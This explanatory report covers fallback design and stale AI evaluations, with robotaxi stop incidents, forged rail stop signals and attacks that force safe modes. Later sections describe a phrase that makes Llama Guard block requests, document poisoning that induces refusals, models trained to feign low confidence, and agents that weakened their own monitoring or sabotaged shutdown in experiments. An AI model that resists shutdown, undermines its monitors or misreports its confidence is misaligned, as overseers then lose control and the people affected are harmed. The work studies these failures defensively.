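The sample would have to be large. Suppose the program wrongly clears one X-ray in 200, and radiologists recheck 50 a week. They will find about one error every four weeks. If the error rate doubles, they will find about one every two weeks, and it could take them months to be sure that anything has changed.

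### The same audit thirteen months later

Facchini (2026) studied what happens to a test result when a provider controls the model, in *Auditing a Moving Target*. Language models received a pitch for a start-up and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their university and their name, which suggested their gender and origin. Testing a model on one pitch took 5,400 calls, 25 for each of 216 founder profiles.

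The audit began in September 2025 with models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. A repeat in September and October 2026 added a model from Anthropic.

The models' preference for founders from prestigious universities persisted throughout. In all 16 tests on the original pitch, they gave more money to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to founders from three less prestigious universities. In October 2026 six models judged five other pitches as well as the original, and the preference appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. Facchini used this preference because it was large enough to track over time, and does not claim that it is unfair.

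The models themselves did not last as well.

| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice given | Notice promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Shutdown set for 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | 3.5 months | None |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | 3 months | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | Removed from the shared service on 14 May 2026 | Not known | 2 to 3 weeks |

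Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name for the second round. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, but the average advantage of an elite university had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000, and a preference for French names over White American ones had disappeared.

In a statistical test of all nine measured effects together, the difference was one that would arise by chance about one time in 200. No single effect passed the strictest test, so the evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for any particular shift. The advantage of an elite university barely changed in the five weeks to October, which makes random variation a less likely explanation for its decline over the year. Facchini could not determine what OpenAI had changed, if anything, and the 2025 data do not record which model answered.

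DeepSeek's newer model shows how an audit of one model could mislead a company that switches to its successor. Among founders who received money, the advantage of those from elite universities shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. But their advantage in the chance of receiving any money grew from 7 percentage points to 33. A company that kept measuring only the size of investments would have concluded that the preference had weakened, although the overall gap had more than doubled.

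The study covers one invented task, and the theory behind it took its present form after the first two rounds. Its results still cast doubt on audits that stay valid for long periods. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission a bias audit of automated hiring tools and accepts the result for up to a year, so an employer could hold an unexpired audit of a model that no longer exists.

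### Changes that nobody announces

Google replaced one of the audited models 24 days after the September 2026 test. From 8 October, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google listed the change in its changelog, but customers couldn't tell from the model's response.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers disclose about changes to their deployed models. DeepSeek had used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten releases over 19 months. Seven providers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the safety report. Such verification is possible in principle, since the hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents. One author did the scoring and the other checked the evidence. The study measures disclosure, so it cannot show how often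 models change.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which customers reach a model, with hourly requests for more than four months. The researchers recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to its next token, which can reveal changes too small to notice in ordinary answers. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, about 15% of the total. Of these changes, 34 affected models with public weights, so customers can't assume that a published model will stay the same when another company hosts it. Two hosting companies declined to discuss the suspected changes, though one, Nebius AI, said that it made changes regularly.

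Many providers do not reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the model's answers. The test looks for "border inputs", where the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, so even a tiny change to the model can shift how often it gives each one. The researchers demonstrated the test on 131 endpoints at about a thirtieth of the cost of other methods.

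Both tests make useful runtime monitors, but they detect any change, including harmless ones. An alarm should start a new evaluation, and the customer has to decide whether to keep using the model while it runs. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes gates that block an update until it has passed the customer's own tests. A gate works well when the customer chooses when to move to a new version, but it can't block a change that the provider has already made without changing the model's name.

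### How long models remain available

Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, report a median of 16.4 months between a model's release and its retirement. The figure comes from only 22 retirements at three providers, and individual models lasted between 4 and 40 months. It excludes models still running, so the typical lifetime may be longer. If a model were audited five months after release and retired at the median age, it would be retired before a one-year audit expired.

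Retiring a model makes its past decisions harder to investigate. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years and logs for at least six months, but these rules do not require them to keep the model running. Without a running model, an investigator may be unable to test whether it would have reached a different decision for another applicant.

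The provider's recommended replacement may not be a good substitute. Ku and Siddiqui compared Llama 3.3 70B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which the hosting company Groq recommended as its replacement. The two models disagreed on 19 of 50 approve-or-decline cases, and approvals fell from 23 with Llama to 6 with GPT-OSS. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because the models almost always repeated their own decisions when asked again. However, the comparison used existing data, and the two models had run with different settings.

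Retiring a model can also remove a fallback. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a plan for returning to the previous version if an update goes wrong, but customers cannot do this if the provider has shut that version down. A company that needs this option could run a model with public weights on its own computers.

### Safety cases that use live measurements

A company whose model or surroundings may change needs to know which parts of its approval a change affects. A safety case can help. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers divide a main claim, such as "the robot does not injure pedestrians", into smaller claims, such as "the obstacle model detects people in fog", until they can support each one with evidence. A dynamic safety case also ties these claims to measurements from the running system.

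*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes that software reopen a claim when a monitor detects a broken assumption, or when confidence in the claim falls below a threshold such as 95%. Engineers would then have to supply new evidence. The researchers have demonstrated only the design stage, for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. Reopening a claim does not stop a robot, so a designer would need to connect it to a trip that puts the robot in a safe mode.

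Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, offer a way to update such claims. They keep separate records for each situation, such as a clear day or a foggy dawn. If a detector has found *r* people and missed *s* in a given situation, its estimated chance of finding the next one is

(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

They tried this with a detector they had trained on road images. On clear days it found 2,758 people and missed 1,484, for an estimated detection rate of 65.0%. On foggy dawns it found 5 and missed 17, for an estimate of 6/24, or 25%. Combining all situations gave 65.3%, which hid the problem with fog.

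Suppose the detector now misses another person, and the car's other sensors give an 80% chance that this is a foggy dawn and a 20% chance that it is a clear day. The method divides the failure in the same proportion. The foggy-dawn record becomes 5 found and 17.8 missed, so its estimate falls to

6/24.8 = 24.2%.

The clear-day record gains only 0.2 of a failure, and its estimate stays at 65.0%. An engineer could keep the car off the road in fog until there is better evidence.

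The method assumes that the detector's reliability in each situation stays about the same, so its estimates adjust slowly when that reliability changes. If a fault made the detector miss the next 100 people on clear days, the estimate would fall only to 2,759/4,344, or 63.5%, because the method gives each of the thousands of old observations as much weight as a new one.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reacts faster. Its example is a traffic cone detector that found 95.7% of the cones in its original tests. During operation, a monitor examines ten camera frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half the cones in a frame. Confidence in the safety claim drops immediately after violations and recovers only gradually during a run without them.

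The test used a simulator, which had the position of every cone. A car on a real road has no record of the cones it misses, so the monitor would need another source of information, such as a second sensor or people who review the images later.

### What ends an approval in aviation

Aviation has rules for when an old test result is no longer valid. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) summarises the ones in DO-330, a standard for the software tools engineers use to develop and check aircraft programs.

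| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The tool, its requirements and its surroundings are all unchanged | The approval still counts |
| Only the surroundings have changed | The approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new surroundings are equivalent |
| The tool has changed | The applicant must renew the approval for every part that the change affects |

A company that wants to keep using the tool must justify doing so. AI evaluations, by contrast, usually have no end date, and people keep citing them until somebody finds a reason to stop. Abraham and Bucknall note that most rules for AI do not clearly define which changes require a new evaluation. They propose requiring one when a model's abilities or refusals shift by more than a set amount, and requiring providers to disclose smaller changes, such as new system instructions.

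Zietsman also scored 34 documents that give AI systems their instructions, and none stated when it should expire or be reviewed. This is weak evidence at best, because the documents are not evaluations and Zietsman designed the scoring method.

The aviation rules would suit AI models well if customers knew about every change. Google's switch from Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 would then require a new audit, because 3.8 would count as a new tool. But an aircraft company decides when to install a new version of a tool, whereas a provider can change a hosted model without the customer doing anything. So along with the burden of proof, either providers must have a duty to announce changes or customers must be able to detect them.

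### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to do this but does not require them. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's language model must therefore keep monitoring the system's performance, but Facchini found no notice period in the Act for changes to the underlying model.

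These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

### Should evaluations have an expiry date?

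A fixed expiry date forces a retest even if the provider has announced no changes and no monitor has raised an alarm. It also requires the operator to show that the system is still safe to use, as aviation does with aircraft.

A set date may bear no relation to how fast things change. The share of patients who triggered the sepsis model's alerts more than doubled within weeks, and Google replaced an audited model in 24 days, so a yearly test would have come too late for both. By contrast, the preference for elite universities was still there after thirteen months, and frequent tests for it would have found nothing new. Facchini therefore recommends auditing again when the model changes instead of at fixed intervals.

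That recommendation depends on learning about the changes, which providers often don't announce. It seems better to treat an evaluation as expired when the model changes, a monitor crosses its stop threshold or a fixed period runs out, whichever happens first. The length of that period depends partly on how hard the tests are to repeat. Software can repeat a 5,400-call audit every month, but a hospital that has to wait for new patients and confirmed diagnoses will need a longer period and must rely more on its monitors.

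## Incident records of driverless cars that stop when unsure

Unlike a hospital, which can pause an outdated model and leave the diagnosis to its doctors, a driverless taxi (robotaxi) has nobody on board to take over. When its software can't decide how to proceed, the car has to stop by itself, often in the middle of a public street. The worst of these stops lead to emergency calls, permit hearings and recalls, so there is an unusually public record of how this AI system's fallback performs.

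### Approved conditions and the minimal risk condition

A car's operational design domain is the conditions in which regulators allow it to drive itself, such as certain areas, road types and weather. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves each company's domain. Waymo is the largest operator in the state. Its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes a November 2025 extension of its domain that added a vehicle called the Ojai and several places, including San Diego and Sacramento.

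A car can leave its domain without moving, for instance when fog comes down. It must then reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. Under the industry standard SAE J3016, a "level 4" car is expected to do this without human help, but a "level 3" car may depend on a person to take over.

The standard sets no minimum for how safe the stop must be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says he has pushed for such a minimum for four years. He writes that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

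### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but ran her over before stopping. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

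Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and published the firm's report in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact, so it headed for the edge of the road. A side camera had the woman's legs in view, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person.

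The collision triggered the fallback, which was to pull over. Pulling over is normally safer than standing in a traffic lane, but only if nobody is under the car, and the car moved without confirming this. Checking the manoeuvre in advance, as Mehmood and colleagues' decision module does, would not have helped if the check had used the same incorrect information about the surroundings.

Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a similar collision. It estimated that without the change, such a crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare to find through ordinary road testing. The DMV had already suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permits to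 carry the public and to test without a human operator.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In doubtful cases, the software sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that the car may cross, and the car waits for the reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant sends advice but does not steer.

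Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation piled up, and some cars waited at junctions or in the middle of them. The cars had a working fallback for a dark signal, but their next fallback, asking a person for confirmation, relied on the assumption that the person would answer promptly, and that assumption failed.

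Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first signals went dark at about noon. At about 3 p.m. the company began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities were losing power. By 5 p.m. the requests far exceeded the usual number, and at 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

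KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the harm. A stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One waited 53 minutes. The agency found 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before.

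### A queue of 80 requests a minute

Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose 20 remote helpers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, and so answer 40 a minute together. If cars send 80 requests a minute, the number of waiting cars grows by 40 every minute.

The queue's growth slows as more cars join it, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If the 80 requests a minute come from 800 cars that each drive for an average of ten minutes before needing help, the queue levels off at about 400 cars. The 400 cars still driving then send 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the helpers can answer. Half the fleet is stopped, and each car waits an average of ten minutes for every ten it drives.

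On an ordinary day, the same team would seem larger than necessary. If each car needed help once every 100 minutes, at unrelated times, the helpers would receive an average of eight requests a minute. They could answer 40, and they would receive more than 20 in only about one minute in 10,000, or roughly once a week.

During the blackout, every car requests help ten times as often, all at once. The cars run the same software and encounter the same dark traffic signals, so the same assumption fails for all of them. The ordinary calculation does not account for this because it treats the requests as independent, as the reactor calculation did with its four measuring channels. A larger fleet makes the problem worse unless the number of helpers available in an emergency grows with it.

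Forty helpers could just keep pace with 80 requests a minute, but most would be idle for the rest of the year. The original 20 could also keep pace if the software settled half of the doubtful cases itself.

The order in which helpers answer requests also matters. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking others. If helpers answer requests strictly in order of arrival, they may clear a car to proceed while the car in front of it is still waiting, and then have to deal with the blocked car again later.

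Waymo has not published how many requests it received, so outsiders cannot calculate its actual queue. KQED's report on a March 2026 hearing states that Waymo had about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars if all were working at once. The SFCTA's summary of the hearing states that the company declined to disclose the ratio.

### Waymo's fix and its critics

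In the days after the blackout, experts who spoke to Axios suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo later blamed the backlog. The connection is still a weakness, because a car without it could get no confirmation, however many helpers were on duty.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that this was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time.

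Waymo had some warning before the blackout that its emergency line could fail, though it called the blackout a novel challenge. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, the city's dispatchers called the line five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. According to the SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

The company has since made two changes to address the shared cause. An alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. The alert is a runtime monitor for the whole fleet, so it can detect patterns that a single car could not. But it covers only dark signals, and a different assumption may be the next to fail across the fleet.

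### Incidents in 2026

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Later that year, several incidents in California involved more than one car or led to official action.

| Incident | Assumption lost | Trigger | What the cars did | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July, San Francisco | Traffic will let a car reach a charger | Gridlock, then empty batteries | Stalled until crews towed them | Traffic jams |
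| 18 November, San Francisco | The streets are passable | Water on the road | Pulled over or stopped in the lane | A blocked lane and stranded riders |
| Early November, Highway 101 | The freeway lanes are open | None | Drove into a construction zone | Danger to workers, no injuries |
| Early November, Interstate 280 | Traffic may move at normal speed | None | One tried to pass a police blockade | Danger to police and other drivers, no collision |

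Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that dozens of cars stalled in traffic after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Stopping is only a temporary safe state for an electric car, because its computers keep using the charge it needs to leave.

*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that during the November flood, a car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the street's few passable lanes. A rider elsewhere in the city posted that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half, and that he could no longer reach the company's support. This single account suggests that the people handling requests may have been overloaded again. Caution about water was reasonable in itself, since firefighters rescued two people from cars stuck in floodwater the same morning.

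Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m., having tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to the Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Five days later, a forecast triggered the fallback, without cars encountering water first. Waymo agreed to pause the service before more heavy rain and unusually high tides arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November and had no end date (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

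On freeways, the cars made the opposite mistake and kept driving when they should have stopped. Waymo paused freeway rides in May after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to correct this and resumed the rides in late July. In November, three cars entered another closed section, near Burlingame. The DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety".

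Under the ban, Waymo may not operate on freeways until it shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). As in the aviation rules for software tools, the operator has to justify continued use. Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not require.

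On 20 November Waymo issued another recall, a software update for closed freeway lanes and for junctions where a person directs the traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes the police manoeuvre that a Waymo car tried to pass on Interstate 280. A patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. Most drivers who have never seen this will slow down anyway.

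A rule to stop when unsure gives no protection if the software never detects uncertainty. A separate source of information could help, such as a live list of closed lanes from the road authority. The car would keep to a low speed limit whenever the list was missing or out of date. The list would not cover an unplanned police manoeuvre, which the car would have to recognise for itself.

### Stopping early or carrying on with less

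Waymo had reasons not to suspend the service at the first dark signal. One of its managers told the March hearing that its protocol is to get riders to their destinations safely, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The city's trains and light rail had also cut their service that day, so riders whose trips were cancelled would have had fewer ways to get home. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, although firefighters found one blocking the road at the burning substation at 2:20 p.m.

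The argument for acting earlier is that a fleet takes a long time to clear. The SFMTA received most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Like the delivery robot with its expiring permit, a fleet has to start leaving early, while the streets are still passable. Waymo could have refused new rides from 3 p.m., when it was already recalling some cars, and let the others finish their trips. That would probably have been better than cancelling everything at noon or waiting until the queue had formed.

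When a single car reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out, Waymo now has it carry on with fewer confirmations. This keeps junctions clear but removes a check that the company had added as a precaution. During the December blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, and the November recall concerned how the cars behaved at police-directed junctions. There is no evidence that the new settings caused the problem, but a car that asks for help less often has to be better at recognising a police officer's signals.

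Cruise's fix made its cars move less after a crash, while Waymo's keeps its cars moving through a blackout. Both can be right, because a car should stay still if someone may be underneath it but move if it is blocking an ambulance. Similarly, closing the isolation valves at Fukushima was safe only if the reactor had other cooling. A car that needs confirmation could reduce the conflict between stopping and moving by requesting it before reaching the junction, and by pulling over at the kerb if no answer arrives within a set time.

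California has given emergency services more control over driverless cars. From July 2026, a state law required companies to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. Officials can also order a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News reports that a company whose cars do not follow the order may lose its permit.

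Such an order is a form of revocation, so it works only if the message gets through and the cars can move. During the blackout, the city sent companies two messages telling them to avoid the area around a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo blocked a fire crew there anyway, and a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message.

### Stops that caused no harm

The Public Utilities Commission requires companies to report every "stoppage event", in which a car is stopped for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo treats its quarterly figures as confidential. At first it also withheld its count of stoppages during the blackout, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, but it released the number three weeks later. The city still had no access to the detailed reports, which include where the cars stopped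 and for how long. The published count therefore covers only the day of the blackout, and there is no published count for an ordinary day to compare it with.

Even that count is hard to interpret. Waymo points out that it includes stops in ordinary congestion, and that it is not always clear afterwards whether a car needed help. Such counts may also include cars that people disabled on purpose. But the 96% of stops that ended with the car driving on by itself were not necessarily harmless, because the car may have blocked a junction for a long time first. The city's count of 42 incidents is probably too low, because its staff put emergency work ahead of writing reports.

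Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings would also not give a valid failure rate. Many stops had nothing to do with a dark signal, and a car that stopped at a dark signal may have crossed it later and been counted in both figures.

As with railway signals, a stop that prevents a crash leaves nothing to report. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 stops a month, of which ten prevent a crash and 20 delay an emergency vehicle. The incident record would contain the 20 delays but not the ten prevented crashes, so a reader might conclude that the cars should stop less often. If the 20 delays came from only 100 stops, the case for changing the stopping rule would be much stronger, but the record would look the same.

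Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers do. Stopping when unsure may contribute to that figure, but crash statistics do not count the delays that stopped cars can cause, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

The SFMTA has asked for the number, duration and location of all stops. With those figures, the city could at least calculate how often a stop holds up an emergency vehicle. Estimating how many crashes the stops prevent would take more work. Waymo could replay a random sample of the stops in a simulator, with the car driving on instead of stopping, and count the collisions.

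## Attacks that force, block or delay the safe mode

The floods, blackouts and traffic jams that stopped Waymo's cars were accidental. Engineers can estimate how often such events occur and build a fallback that handles most of them. But an attacker looks for the event that the design handles worst and causes it repeatedly.

Suppose a monitor on the delivery robot misses one dangerous situation in 10,000. That may be good enough in ordinary use. But an attacker who buys the same model of robot and tries 10,000 different dangerous situations has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the monitor misses. An attacker who finds one can then use it every time.

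Redundancy also gives less protection against attacks than against accidents. A reactor's four measuring channels rarely fail together by accident, but an attacker who can change a program that all four share can disable them at once. Checksums, which are numbers computed from a message's contents, have a similar limit. They expose almost any accidental change, but an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match. Only a check that depends on a secret key, such as a digital signature, exposes deliberate changes.

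An attacker may want to force the system into its safe mode needlessly, block or delay the switch when it is necessary, or control either the safe mode itself or the party that renews the system's permission. Forcing the safe mode is the easiest of these attacks, because a system that stops whenever something seems wrong gives an attacker many ways to stop it.

### Forged stop signals on Polish railways

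At about 11:30 p.m. one night in late August 2023, someone stopped more than 20 trains near the Polish city of Szczecin by broadcasting the railway's emergency signal, called radio-stop, which makes trains within range brake. Traffic resumed at around 2 a.m., according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. The radio system used no encryption or authentication (Paganini, 2023, *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*), so a copied signal worked as well as a real one.

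Days later, forged signals stopped 25 trains in four regions, according to *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* put the average delay at seven minutes.

The problem was already old when the attacks made international news. Poland's state audit office (NIK) published these figures in *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024).

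| Year | Unauthorized signals | Total delay in minutes | Average delay per signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 488 | 495 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | 440 | 1,785 | 4.1 |
| 2022 | 482 | 560 | 1.2 |
| 2023, to 30 September | 561 | 1,494 | 2.7 |

These delays look too small. If 20 trains near Szczecin had each waited two and a half hours, they would have lost 3,000 minutes, twice the total for the first nine months of 2023. Either most of them left much sooner or the count is incomplete.

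Polish authorities disagree about the danger. The network operator said in 2023 that passengers had been safe, because radio-stop is separate from the equipment that controls rail traffic. But ABW (2025), the internal security agency, announced the arrest of a man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for over a year, and said he had risked a major disaster. The operator is right that the ordinary signals still protect a stopped train from the one behind. But an attacker can choose where the train stops, and a bridge is a bad place to evacuate it.

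The railway limits the harm by resuming quickly. In Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, the operator's head says that the dispatcher and driver immediately check whether the signal came from their area, and if it did not, the train leaves within minutes. But there are about two forged signals a day across the country, so staff may start to assume that the next one is false.

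The proper remedy is a stop signal that outsiders cannot forge, and digital radio can provide one. PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced in February that digital radio would soon cover about 1,500 kilometres of line. The full project covers about 13,800 kilometres, and Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), the infrastructure ministry, could not give a completion date. The ministry can switch off the old signal only once the new system is running, and attackers can forge the old signal for as long as trains accept it.

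Readers commenting on *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier, 2023) raised two problems that authentication alone would not solve. An attacker could record a valid encrypted signal and replay it, unless the equipment can tell old signals from new ones. Radio interference could also prevent a genuine stop signal from arriving, in which case the train would keep going. Another reader predicted that the railway would respond to a mass attack by disabling the automatic brakes, which would also block necessary automatic stops.

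### Traffic cones and driverless cars

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Mission Local (2023) reported that Waymo and Cruise cars treated cones as a sign of emergency. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reported that a car with a cone on its hood stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone, and counted dozens of such incidents over a few months.

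A cone normally shows that somebody wants traffic to stop or go around, and the cars relied on that assumption without checking whether the cone made sense. A program could use two camera images to work out that a cone moving with the car is on the car. But a firefighter might also use a cone to keep a car still, so ignoring it could be dangerous. It would be safer for the car to stop and ask a remote operator to look through its cameras. That takes staff time, and protesters who disabled many cars at once could create the kind of queue that formed during the San Francisco blackout.

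A stopped car may also be unsafe for the people inside. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, mentions a vandalism incident that left a Waymo passenger helpless and in grave danger. A human driver might edge away from an attacker, but a car cannot if it stays still whenever somebody stands close to it. Letting it push forward would risk repeating the Cruise crash, in which the car moved with a person underneath.

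### Making AI systems refuse valid requests

A language model's usual fallback is to refuse, and attackers can force that too. Many companies use a second model to block harmful requests. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed that a harmless-looking phrase of about 30 characters could make one such model, Meta's Llama Guard 3, block more than 97% of users' requests. The attacker needs access to the user's software to hide the phrase in the template that the software adds to every request.

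In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025) studied assistants that search a collection of documents before answering. Adding one document could make an assistant decline to answer a chosen question, apparently because it lacked the information or because the answer would be unsafe. This attack is easier where outsiders can add documents, as on a public wiki.

In both experiments, text from an untrusted source could trigger the fallback. One defence is to repeat a refused request without the template or with different documents, and to alert an administrator if the result changes. This requires extra computation. It also gives people with harmful requests a second attempt, so the safeguard should still check the user's own words.

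The company that runs a model may also be the attacker. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser and colleagues (2025) trained models to report low confidence about selected cases while remaining accurate. A lender could use such a model to turn away applicants from one district and blame the model's uncertainty.

An auditor can detect this by comparing confidence with accuracy. If a model reports 60% confidence in a group of cases but gets 95% of them right, somebody may have lowered its confidence on purpose. The auditor needs test cases from the affected district and proof that the scores come from the model the lender uses. A proposed cryptographic method provides this proof without revealing the model.

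### Malware in a plant's safety controllers

A chemical plant has safety controllers, separate computers that shut it down when a measurement such as pressure crosses a limit. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram these controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the investigators discovered the malware only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

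According to the security company FireEye, the shutdown began when the programs on redundant processors failed a check that compares them. Such a check can detect faults as well as tampering, and it worked here. The plant was also lucky, since a more careful attacker might have passed the check.

With control of the safety controllers, the attackers could have shut the plant down whenever they liked, or disabled the shutdown and then driven the process into a dangerous state. The accidental trip ended the attack before anyone could see which they intended.

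The safety controllers were supposed to be independent of everything else, but the attackers reached them through an engineer's workstation. Each controller had a physical key switch that could prevent reprogramming, but the plant had left the switches in the position that allowed it. A remote attacker can't turn such a key, but somebody has to walk to the controller for every update, so people are tempted to leave the switch unlocked.

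A monitor for an AI agent needs the same separation. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, so interference with a safe mode can also come from inside the system.

Perez argues that a stop must depend on controls the agent cannot alter, because instructions are unreliable. In experiments that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Those tests were artificial, and the rate was about 16% in a more realistic set of scenarios. A designer does not need to know the true rate, because a model's output has no effect until other software carries it out. Whatever the model writes, an operator can stop the agent by revoking its credentials or cutting its connection, as long as the agent has no permission to restore them.

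### Changes too slow to notice

An attacker can also leave the monitor running and stay below its threshold. Suppose a monitor compares the robot's average error this week with last week's and raises an alarm if the error has grown by more than 10%. An attacker who increases the error by 5% a week never triggers the alarm. After 26 weeks, the error is about 3.6 times as large (1.05²⁶).

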